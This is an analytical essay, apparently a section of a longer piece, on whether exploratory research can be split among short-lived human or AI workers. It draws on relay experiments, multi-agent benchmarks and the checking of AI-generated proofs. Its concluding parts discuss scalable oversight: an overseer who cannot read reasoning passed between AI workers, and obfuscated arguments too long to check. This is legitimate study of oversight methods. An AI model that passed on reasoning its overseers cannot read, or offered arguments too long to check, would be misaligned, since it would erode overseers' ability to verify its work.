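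Choosing manageable subproblems can also have drawbacks. In *Self-directed gameplay reveals common and divergent patterns in human problem-solving*, Cheyette and colleagues give a preliminary analysis of 85,919 games that 2,258 people played on a puzzle website. Most players avoided complex subproblems even when solving them would have revealed more about the whole puzzle. The fastest solvers avoided them less, though they may simply have had more skill or better memories. A worker with 15 minutes has a similar reason to pass over a large question whose answer would help everyone else. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) find that people assembling objects do consider later effort when they choose subgoals, but in that study the later effort is their own.

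### Language models and effort

Many language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every extra token takes time and costs money. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to these models. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and another thousand tokens cost 1 cent. If those tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 75 per cent, they are worth 1.5 cents and the model should continue. It should stop and answer if they would raise the chance only from 90 to 95 per cent, because that gain is worth just 0.5 cents.

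In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models often kept working on easy puzzles after finding the right answer. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote less, even though they were well below their length limit. Critics objected that some of the hardest puzzles had no solution or needed longer answers than the models could write. Writing less can also be the right choice, since a good metareasoner gives up early on a problem it has no chance of solving. Showing that the models stopped too soon would require making them continue and checking whether they did better. The models tested are now several generations old.

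Kirgis and colleagues' agents provide clearer evidence of poorly allocated effort, because they stopped exploring early and left much of their budget unspent. They had no other use for that money, so even a small chance of success would have justified trying another approach.

The opposite mistake is to keep paying for attempts that are unlikely to succeed. GPT-6 Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, about three per problem. If an agent considered each problem separately and started by treating all success rates as equally likely, then after three failures it would still give the next attempt a 1/5 chance of success. At $300 an attempt, it would expect to pay $1,500 per solution. If it instead assumed that all 56 problems had the same unknown success rate, it would put the chance at 1/174 and expect to pay about $52,000. The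 truth is probably somewhere in between, because some of the problems are presumably easier than others. But an agent that had seen only its own three failures could not make the second estimate.

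## Handing a search from one short-lived worker to the next

A worker who keeps no memory knows about earlier failures only if somebody wrote them down, and reading about them uses some of the few minutes she has to work. From September to November 2018, Ought tested how well people could work under these limits by asking programmers to play the ten-minute-turn relay game that Shlegeris had proposed.

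### Forty problems in ten-minute turns

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

The first player saw only the problem and used a shared document for notes and a shared editor for code. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this work took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

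The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. They were spread unevenly across the problems. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer and so got 50 minutes at most, while the average was 72 minutes, which looks like enough for many of the problems.

Some chains went much better than others. On the problem Prize Strings, the players built on one another's work and had the answer after three attempts. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about 0.00000001.

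The longest chain had 41 players, who were counting numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program used a list of true-or-false values to track which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought the error had probably contributed to the chain's failure, because the program had become too large for anyone to find the faulty line in ten minutes.

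One player later said that when he took over, he sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but included no clear next step. On a few problems, he spent all ten minutes reading. He got furthest when the notes described a specific task. On one problem about prime numbers, for instance, the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was much harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

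Players also developed helpful habits. They labelled their notes with brackets and crossed out old material so that others could skip it. On one messy problem, they spent several turns cleaning up the document and writing down next steps. The project's leader wanted software that would hide details until a player asked for them. He also came to think that whoever sets a subtask should first decide what its answer must contain.

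The critic who wrote the 2022 rant against factored cognition had heard a bleaker account from a participant. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work until somebody, supposedly usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If this is accurate, even the four successes are weak evidence for decomposition, because one talented player could solve the problem in a single turn. But the account is second-hand, the critic remembered the turns as roughly five minutes long, and Ought's own example of Prize Strings doesn't fit it.

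Ought concluded more narrowly that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. It was unsure because it hadn't rigorously compared the two. Practice might have improved the results, and the project's leader said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault.

One researcher had expected a poor result before anyone played. He predicted that Shlegeris's problem about cubes would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 1,500 players. He thought the fifth player on a 45-minute problem might well ignore the first four and solve it alone. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

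### When reading uses up the turn

A simple model shows how a chain can run out of time. Suppose every player adds notes that take 15 seconds to read (about 60 words), and nobody ever deletes any. The nth player then spends 15(n − 1) seconds reading. The 11th loses two and a half minutes, and the 41st, who is the first player's fortieth successor, loses all ten. Together, the 40 players before her spend

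15 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 11,700 seconds

on reading, which is 195 minutes. Only 205 of their 400 minutes go into the problem, and adding more players after that achieves nothing. (The 15 seconds are an assumption, so the match with the 41 players in Ought's longest chain is a coincidence.)

Longer turns would help a lot, as long as players didn't also write more. With 30-minute turns, reading would not fill a whole turn until the 121st player, and the total time left to work on the problem would rise from 205 minutes to 1,815. If players wrote three times as much in turns three times as long, the total would only triple.

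Condensing the notes helps too. Suppose every tenth player spends the whole turn reducing the notes to a summary that takes one minute to read. The first 40 players then get 297 productive minutes, even though four of them only write summaries. The chain can also go on indefinitely, with 72 productive minutes in every 100. At least one of Ought's teams came up with a rule like this and wrote it in its document.

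But the summary has to stay the same length while the search goes on. After 100 turns, the players' notes would take 22.5 minutes to read, and the summary still takes one minute. Whoever condenses the notes has to decide what to drop without knowing what will turn out to matter. If a detail has an 80 per cent chance of being kept in each round, it has an 11 per cent chance of being kept through ten.

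Archiving the full notes, with pointers from the summary, would avoid deleting anything. But a player would still need a reason to look up a particular old note, and the summary would have to provide it.

### What notes leave out

The most obvious loss in a handoff is the record of dead ends, but in the simplest case, forgetting them only makes the search a little less than twice as long on average. Suppose 20 approaches look equally good, exactly one works, and each takes one turn to try. Workers who know what has failed need 10.5 turns on average, while those who know nothing about earlier attempts and choose at random need 20.

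The loss is greater when a failed attempt gives information about untried approaches. If every failed attempt showed which half of the remaining approaches to discard, five turns would always be enough. People who work on the mutilated chessboard learn from their failures in this way, because the two squares left over always have the same colour. A note that reads "tried to cover the board, didn't work" omits which squares were left over. The player who wrote it may not have noticed their colours, and the next player can't notice them without a record of the failed arrangement.

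The reason for abandoning a path also matters. "Approach B gives the wrong answer" could mean that the idea is mistaken or that the program has a bug, like the one in Ought's longest chain. A player who remembers writing the program in a hurry would suspect a bug, but her successor, who has only that sentence, will probably rule out B.

Hunches are the hardest thing to pass on, especially if Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge. Even when a researcher can put a hunch into words, such as "there may be something in the symmetry here", it takes her successor as long to read as a firm result does and is much less useful to him. The next person to condense the notes is therefore likely to cut it.

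Notes can also do harm by including too much. In one experiment, a series of people each tried to improve a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that recipients stopped experimenting too soon. If each worker in a relay writes down its best explanation for the next, the workers might settle on a wrong one for the same reason.

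### A textbook by people who have one day

Some tasks may be impossible to hand over because the ideas take longer to learn than a worker's lifetime. In 2016 Christiano gave the example of writing a very good textbook on general relativity. The workers are copies of one person who has never encountered calculus, and each copy has a single day. The natural ways of writing the book all need at least one copy who understands the theory, and it may be impossible to teach it to her in a day.

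Better notes don't solve this. Suppose the mathematics alone takes 300 hours to learn and each worker has only eight. The first workers could find or write an excellent calculus course, but each later worker would finish only a few chapters before her day ended, and the next would have to start from the beginning.

Enough workers could still check every derivation in the book without understanding the theory, because somebody who has never heard of a derivative can use a table of rules to check that one line of a calculation follows from the line before. The difficulty Christiano raised is that the workers also have to write correct explanations of the theory, so the group would have to understand something that no member understands. He thought this sounded hard, and that the most interesting obstacle to amplifying human workers was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy to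 understand.

In his framework, distillation does not get around this, because if no arrangement of copies could write the textbook, no number of rounds of training would produce a system that could.

Christiano chose someone without calculus to make the case as hard as possible. If the person copied were a physicist, every worker would start the day already knowing the theory. The example therefore matters only when research needs a concept that nobody has yet and that takes longer than one worker's life to learn. Many concepts take less time. For example, the definition of J(x) in the proof about large numbers takes a minute to read, however long it took someone to think of it.

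### A million workers with one move each

Even extremely short-lived workers can complete a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

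The model made one move per call. Each prompt contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the new position.

Even a small error rate would ruin such a long chain. If each move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several answers at each step and accepted one when it was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

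pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the whole chain succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. With k = 2, it would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with a small, inexpensive model, and every move was correct.

The vote works only if errors are mostly independent. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. In Ought's longest chain, the players all built on the same faulty line. If three of them had written that part of the program separately and compared results, they would have had a good chance of finding the mistake.

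Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such extreme decomposition might let AI systems solve problems on the scale of organisations and societies. Their experiment supports this only for problems that somebody already knows how to divide. They took the definition of a step as given, and they put the strategy in every prompt to study how well models carry out instructions separately from how well they think of a method. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. The strategy for this puzzle was easy to find because it was the one language models most often suggest themselves.

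The puzzle also avoids the problem of growing notes. The positions of 20 disks take the same few words to describe after ten moves as after a million, and the next worker needs nothing else, including why an earlier worker moved a disk or what other moves she considered. Forgetting can even help. *LEAD* (2026), which also tests isolated steps on the Towers of Hanoi, explains that a model that sees only the current state can't be misled by accumulated errors in its earlier reasoning. An unfinished research project has no such compact state, because a list of its current results leaves out most of what its researchers have learned about where to look next.

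### Written notes and private reasoning

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a test closer to exploratory search. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment how each one works and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the AI needs, squared and capped at 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25 per cent on that level, and a total of 60 per cent doesn't mean that the model solved 60 per cent of the games.

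The software that connects a model to the games, known as a harness, determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider's version uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

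| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the provider's. In its notes, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. If good notes could replace memory, the gap between the harnesses should have been much smaller.

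OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

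Both results suggest that carried-over memory matters when a searcher has to learn during the search. But neither isolates the effect of memory, because the harness changed two things at once in each case. OpenAI, which sells the service its article recommends, reports that the model thought less before each action and learned better once it kept its reasoning, but gives no separate scores for the two settings.

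The bottom row of the table is especially hard to interpret. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the provider's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so something else in the provider's harness may account for much of the gain.

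Training could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI says its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so Astra may have had little practice at writing notes for a successor that has nothing else to go on. Ought's players had the same disadvantage. Because the standard harness also passes on notes, the comparison is between two kinds of memory and doesn't show how much either improves on having no memory. The games are also much simpler than research, with fixed rules and definite goals.

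A cleaner experiment would first train a model to write hand-over notes. It would then keep the games and the number of tokens the same and vary only whether the next request includes the notes, the full list of moves or the private reasoning.

ARC Prize could not see what the provider's harness carried over. If private reasoning turned out to make most of the difference, that would be a problem for factored cognition, because an overseer who has to read every message between workers could not let them pass on reasoning she can't read.

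## Searching in parallel

A relay has only one person working at a time. If many people search at once, nobody has to read a long history before starting, but several of them may try the same thing. Suppose 100 workers each pick one of 100 approaches at random. The chance that all of them miss a given approach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so they try about 63 of the 100. Covering 99 approaches this way would take about 460 workers.

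People's choices also tend to cluster. Suppose there are 100 approaches, and each of 100 workers picks one of the ten popular ones 80 per cent of the time and one of the other 90 the rest of the time. Together they cover about 28 approaches. Copies of one model are especially prone to clustering because they share the same tendencies.

A shared list fixes the problem with little effort. If workers cross off each approach as they take it, they cover all 100, whatever their preferences. The list helps less if a worker can fail with a good approach, because some of the duplicated work would then serve as a second attempt. If exactly one approach works and a worker who tries it succeeds half the time, the group succeeds 50 per cent of the time with the list and 39 per cent without it.

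### When more searchers save time

The program described earlier has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in one hour and otherwise takes 1,000, so it averages about 900 hours. If 100 copies start together, at least one is almost certain to finish within an hour, which makes the group nearly 900 times as fast on average. Parallel search works very well when run times have a long tail like this, with some runs taking vastly longer than others. But restarting a single copy every hour already cuts its average to ten hours, and the 100 copies are only about ten times as fast as that. If every run took between nine and eleven hours, 100 copies would save only about an hour.

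Independent search also helps little with a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas in a fixed order, and each attempt at the next lemma succeeds 10 per cent of the time. One worker needs 100 attempts on average. If ten workers never communicate, the first to find all ten lemmas needs about 60. If they share each lemma as soon as one of them finds it, they need only about 15 rounds, with each worker making one attempt per round. Adding more workers can't reduce this below ten rounds.

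Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *The ANTS Problem*, worked out what searchers can achieve if they cannot communicate at all once they set off. Their model is based on desert ants, which rarely communicate outside the nest. Searchers start at one point of a grid and look for a treasure D steps away, without knowing D. Apart from a constant factor, k searchers need at least

D + D²/k

steps. Somebody has to walk the D steps to the treasure, and the group has to check on the order of D² points, which it can at best divide equally. If D is 100, the formula gives 10,100 for one searcher, 200 for 100 searchers and 101 for 10,000. The first 99 extra searchers cut the time about fiftyfold, and the next 9,900 only halve it.

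Searchers can come within a constant factor of this bound without communicating on the way if they know their number to within a factor of two when they leave. If they have no idea how many they are, the factor grows slightly faster than the logarithm of k. The best strategy depends on the group's size because enough searchers have to stay close to the start to find nearby treasures quickly, but a large group that does so wastes effort on overlapping paths.

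The method of search also matters. Feinerman and Korman cite results showing that k random walkers search some networks about k times as fast as one walker, but on a finite two-dimensional grid the speedup grows only with the logarithm of k.

An organiser could easily tell a million copies of an AI model how many of them there are. The search model also requires that searchers know the space and recognise the treasure when they reach it, which is harder to arrange. Adding searchers also doesn't reduce the D in the formula, just as it doesn't reduce the ten lemmas in the proof.

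### How many should work on each approach

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches. He pointed out that the best division for the community may differ from the one that results when each scientist backs the approach she thinks most likely to succeed.

Suppose exactly one of two approaches can work, with a 70 per cent chance that it is A and a 30 per cent chance that it is B. Each of ten scientists has a 30 per cent chance of success if she works on the right approach. If all ten choose A, the group succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If six choose A and four choose B, it succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The tenth person on A adds almost nothing, because one of the other nine would probably have succeeded without her.

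Kitcher argued that a desire for personal credit can improve the division. Suppose everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning a single prize. With all ten scientists on A, each has a 6.8 per cent chance of winning, but one who moved to B alone would have a 9 per cent chance. A second scientist would also gain by moving, but a third would not. With eight scientists on A and two on B, the group succeeds 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when all ten work on A.

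Copies of one model that share a goal don't need a prize. An organiser could assign six to A and four to B. Even without an organiser, they would succeed 82 per cent of the time if each chose A with 60 per cent probability. If they were told only to pick the most promising approach, all ten would choose A. Like Weitzman's rule, these calculations assume known odds and a complete list of approaches.

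### Sharing results without losing variety

Workers who share results can build on one another's successes, but they may also all settle on the same mediocre idea. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in 2007. Each simulated worker copies a better solution if someone it is connected to has one, and otherwise tries small changes to its own. In a dense network, a fairly good solution soon reaches everyone and the search stalls. Solutions spread more slowly in a sparse network, so workers explore different ones for longer and the group ends up with a better result.

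Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite with real people. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though researchers expected features of the problem to favour slow ones. Mason and Watts attributed this partly to the network's effect on how individuals chose between looking for new solutions and using those they already had.

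A later experiment supported Lazer and Friedman. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build predictive models in eight pairs of competitions. In one, they chose which of 14 variables to include, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add a variable, remove one or copy somebody else's model. In each pair, members of one group saw the four best models in their whole group, while members of the other saw only the models of four fixed neighbours.

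After the first round, the average model was 69 per cent better in the fully connected groups, where people saw everyone's results. By the end, the groups that saw only neighbours' results had found the better model in all eight pairs. In four of those pairs it was the best possible model, which no fully connected group found. Both kinds of group spent about the same share of their turns exploring, but people in the fully connected groups had copied the same few models, so they were exploring around the same places.

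The rules of Brackbill and Centola's experiment may explain part of the difference from Mason and Watts's results. If a change made a participant's model worse, the software notified her and restored the previous model. She could therefore escape a dead end only by copying somebody or finding a single change that helped. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* shows that a simulation can produce either result, depending on how people decide what to copy.

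Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation, that copying is only one way to use a contact. In their simulation, each of 16 workers has one of 100 skills and can see possible next steps that match it. A worker who collaborates keeps her own solution and asks her contacts what steps they would see from there. The sparse network did better than the dense one when workers only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. On a problem with many dead ends, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by the same number of people working separately. Copying did raise the average member's result, and Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later.

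In this model, a contact helps a collaborator only if their skills differ. Copies of one person would all see the same next steps, so they would gain nothing from asking one another for help and could only copy each other's work. If the model is right, identical workers looking for one good solution should mostly work separately. In practice, copies can differ in what they have read or been told, and an organiser could deliberately give them different material.

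The kind of information people share may matter as much as how widely they share it. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person networks a complex problem that required gathering information and then proposing theories. People in tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that a group could share observations immediately and hold back explanations for a while, although the experiment didn't test that.

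### Polymath and the Equational Theories Project

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried an open collaboration on his blog. He wanted to know whether many people could solve a problem that does not naturally split into many subtasks, and chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if you mark a fixed fraction of the squares on a tic-tac-toe board with enough dimensions, you cannot avoid completing a line. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that it was true, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

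Gowers announced a solution within six weeks, after nearly 1,000 comments. But Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. One of them was Terence Tao, who, like Gowers, has won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Turning the argument into a paper took until October, partly because it was scattered across the comments.

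Gowers thought the Polymath group was fast because a line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert may be obviously hopeless to another, who can save the first expert weeks of work. Tao doubted that the method would work as well on famous conjectures, because experts already know the dead ends. Polymath is good evidence that people can share a search that nobody has divided up in advance, but weak evidence for factored cognition, because participants could read the whole discussion and keep thinking about it for weeks.

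Tao later took part in a project with a very different structure. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how over fifty contributors settled 22,028,942 questions about simple algebraic laws. The laws concern an operation ◇ that combines any two members of a set to give a third. The commutative law, for example, is x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and the project asked of each one whether it implies each of the others:

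4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

One such question is whether the commutative law implies the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). It doesn't. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the operation is commutative but not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

The project began in September 2024 and answered the last question on 14 April 2025. Contributors claimed tasks on a website that prevented two people from claiming the same one. The proof checker Lean verified every contribution, so contributors didn't have to trust one another's work. Earlier Polymath projects had relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, which would have been impossible with 22 million statements.

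About 37 per cent of the implications were true, but the contributors had to prove only 10,657 of them directly. The rest followed from two rules. If law A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C. An implication also remains true if you swap the operation's two inputs everywhere in both laws. False implications were easier to settle in bulk, because a single example like the average can refute many at once.

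The project had a complete list of questions from the start, which exploratory search usually lacks, and its organisers had chosen the topic partly because it suited this way of working. But they had no list of methods. Bolan and colleagues explain that progress came when somebody found an idea that helped automated provers with one or more of the remaining pairs. Perhaps two dozen false implications, about one question in a million, needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months, and its solution combined many of the methods developed for other cases and needed over 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors.

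### Teams of language models

Companies now often run several language models on one task, with mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had about the same total number of steps as the single agent.

In one kind of team, the agents worked independently, and the system simply joined their answers. In another, a coordinating agent divided the task and combined the results. The last two columns of the table show how much higher or lower these teams scored than a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

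| Task | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could look at company filings, another at news and regulation, and a third at the effects on operations, without waiting for each other. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but only the third agent's job was necessary, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already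 see the inventory.

In the other two kinds of team, agents talked to one another directly, and one kind also had a coordinator. Both also scored about 40 per cent lower than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks. Agents that debated as equals did best on web research, with a gain of 9 per cent. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams scored almost the same as a single agent.

Teams also duplicated a lot of work. Kim and colleagues report an overlap of 41 to 50 per cent between agents in the communicating teams, although they define overlap in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents did and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs.

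The fixed budget makes this a fair test of efficiency, but it limits what teams can do because each member had fewer steps than the single agent. That must hurt on a long sequence of moves. Joining the answers of independent agents without picking out the best one is also an unusually weak way to combine them. The software and computer administration results rest on only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. Newer models may coordinate better, or may need teams less, since Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce scores once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks.

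None of the six sets of tasks requires much exploratory search. In the financial tasks, an analyst could name the parts before starting.

### Which parts of the search divide

Trying candidates is the easiest part of the search to divide, as long as each worker can tell whether her candidate has worked. The group needs little more than a list of what people have already tried, and with an automatic checker such as Lean, they don't have to trust one another.

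Workers can also split the task of generating varied candidates, but only if something makes them differ. Polymath and the Equational Theories Project brought together people with different expertise. Copies of one model would need different instructions, different reading material or some randomness, because otherwise they would mostly produce duplicate candidates.

The hardest part of the search to divide among workers is noticing that two partial results belong together, because one worker has to see both. Suppose a group has produced 1,000 partial results. They form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair to a different worker for 15 minutes would take about 125,000 hours of work. Checking every set of three would take 166 million assignments. One person could read all the results in 83 hours, spending five minutes on each. She might miss a connection, but she would have a chance of noticing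 one between any of the results.

A group can avoid most of these comparisons if it knows what kind of connection to look for. In the Equational Theories Project, a program could combine "A implies B" with "B implies C" without understanding the laws, which is largely how 10,657 proofs settled over eight million questions. AlphaGeometry 2's parallel searches can also share facts about the original figure, because its engine can combine any facts that fit its rules. There was no such rule for the hardest implication in the Equational Theories Project, and people had to work out which of their earlier constructions would fit together.

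## Whether only the checking needs to be decomposed

If connections between results are hard to notice when a search is split into small pieces, one person or one large model could do the whole search, even if its thinking is opaque, and short-lived workers could only check what it finds. Supporters of decomposition would then not have to claim that small questions lead to discoveries. They could still claim that an overseer can judge work it could not have produced alone, which is what supervision requires.

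This reply relies on many answers being easier to check than to find. If you look for a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, you succeed on the 23rd division, by 83. If somebody gives you the factors 83 and 97, you can check them with one multiplication, which you can split into 80 × 97 = 7,760 and 3 × 97 = 291 and then add the results. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a long calculation or a lucky guess.

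It is also much easier to see how to divide a check than a search, because the checker already has the finished answer. Formal proofs are the best case, because a worker can check each line by looking only at the few earlier lines it depends on. In practice, a program such as Lean does this. For tasks like this, supervision would still work even if premises 3 and 4 were both true of the search. Even Zhu accepts that explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results.

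### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

This division of labour had a large practical test in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs could contain errors.

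Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42 per cent, or about 156 of the 372. That left over 200 for people to check. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if the reply is right, since Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign.

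Later assessments were still cautious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the results that Lean has not checked.

People would find it hard to fill that gap. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The result could still be correct, so a weaker model's opinion is no substitute for a step-by-step check. Later in October, OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills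 theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. If an expert needed an hour per page, reading it once would take more than half a year of full-time work.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0, and a formula copied carelessly from a paper can change its meaning. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement is usually a much smaller job than checking its proof, because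 the statement may take a few lines and the proof thousands, but it requires someone who understands the definitions.

A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false because at x = 0 that product is −1 and p(x) is 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it wrote a different, valid proof using the correct roots, and Lean accepted it.

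Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean version. Another has a different bound in Lean and a different argument for it. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So we can trust the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still has to check that lemma.

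### Results without a short certificate

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime. Many research outputs have no known certificate. A research direction may take years to prove worthwhile, and a good design has to satisfy people who may disagree about what they want. Si and colleagues' study of research ideas showed that reading a proposal carefully is a poor substitute for a certificate.

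Claims that no better option exists are hard to check even when the goal is precise. Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 towns and return to the first. Anyone can confirm that a proposed route is under 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. The obvious way to confirm that no route is shorter is to compare about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Most computer scientists believe there is no general way to give short proofs of such claims that can be checked quickly.

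Some negative claims do have short certificates, such as the colour argument about the mutilated chessboard. An opaque searcher could hand such an argument to the checkers, but it would have to find one first. A list of failed attempts is not enough, and that was all Kirgis and colleagues' agent had for its claim about detectors.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Even when a searcher can give an argument for its answer, the argument may be too long for people to check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a fairly short computation by an AI system can become infeasibly long when rewritten in steps that a person can judge. If the rewriting squared the number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion.

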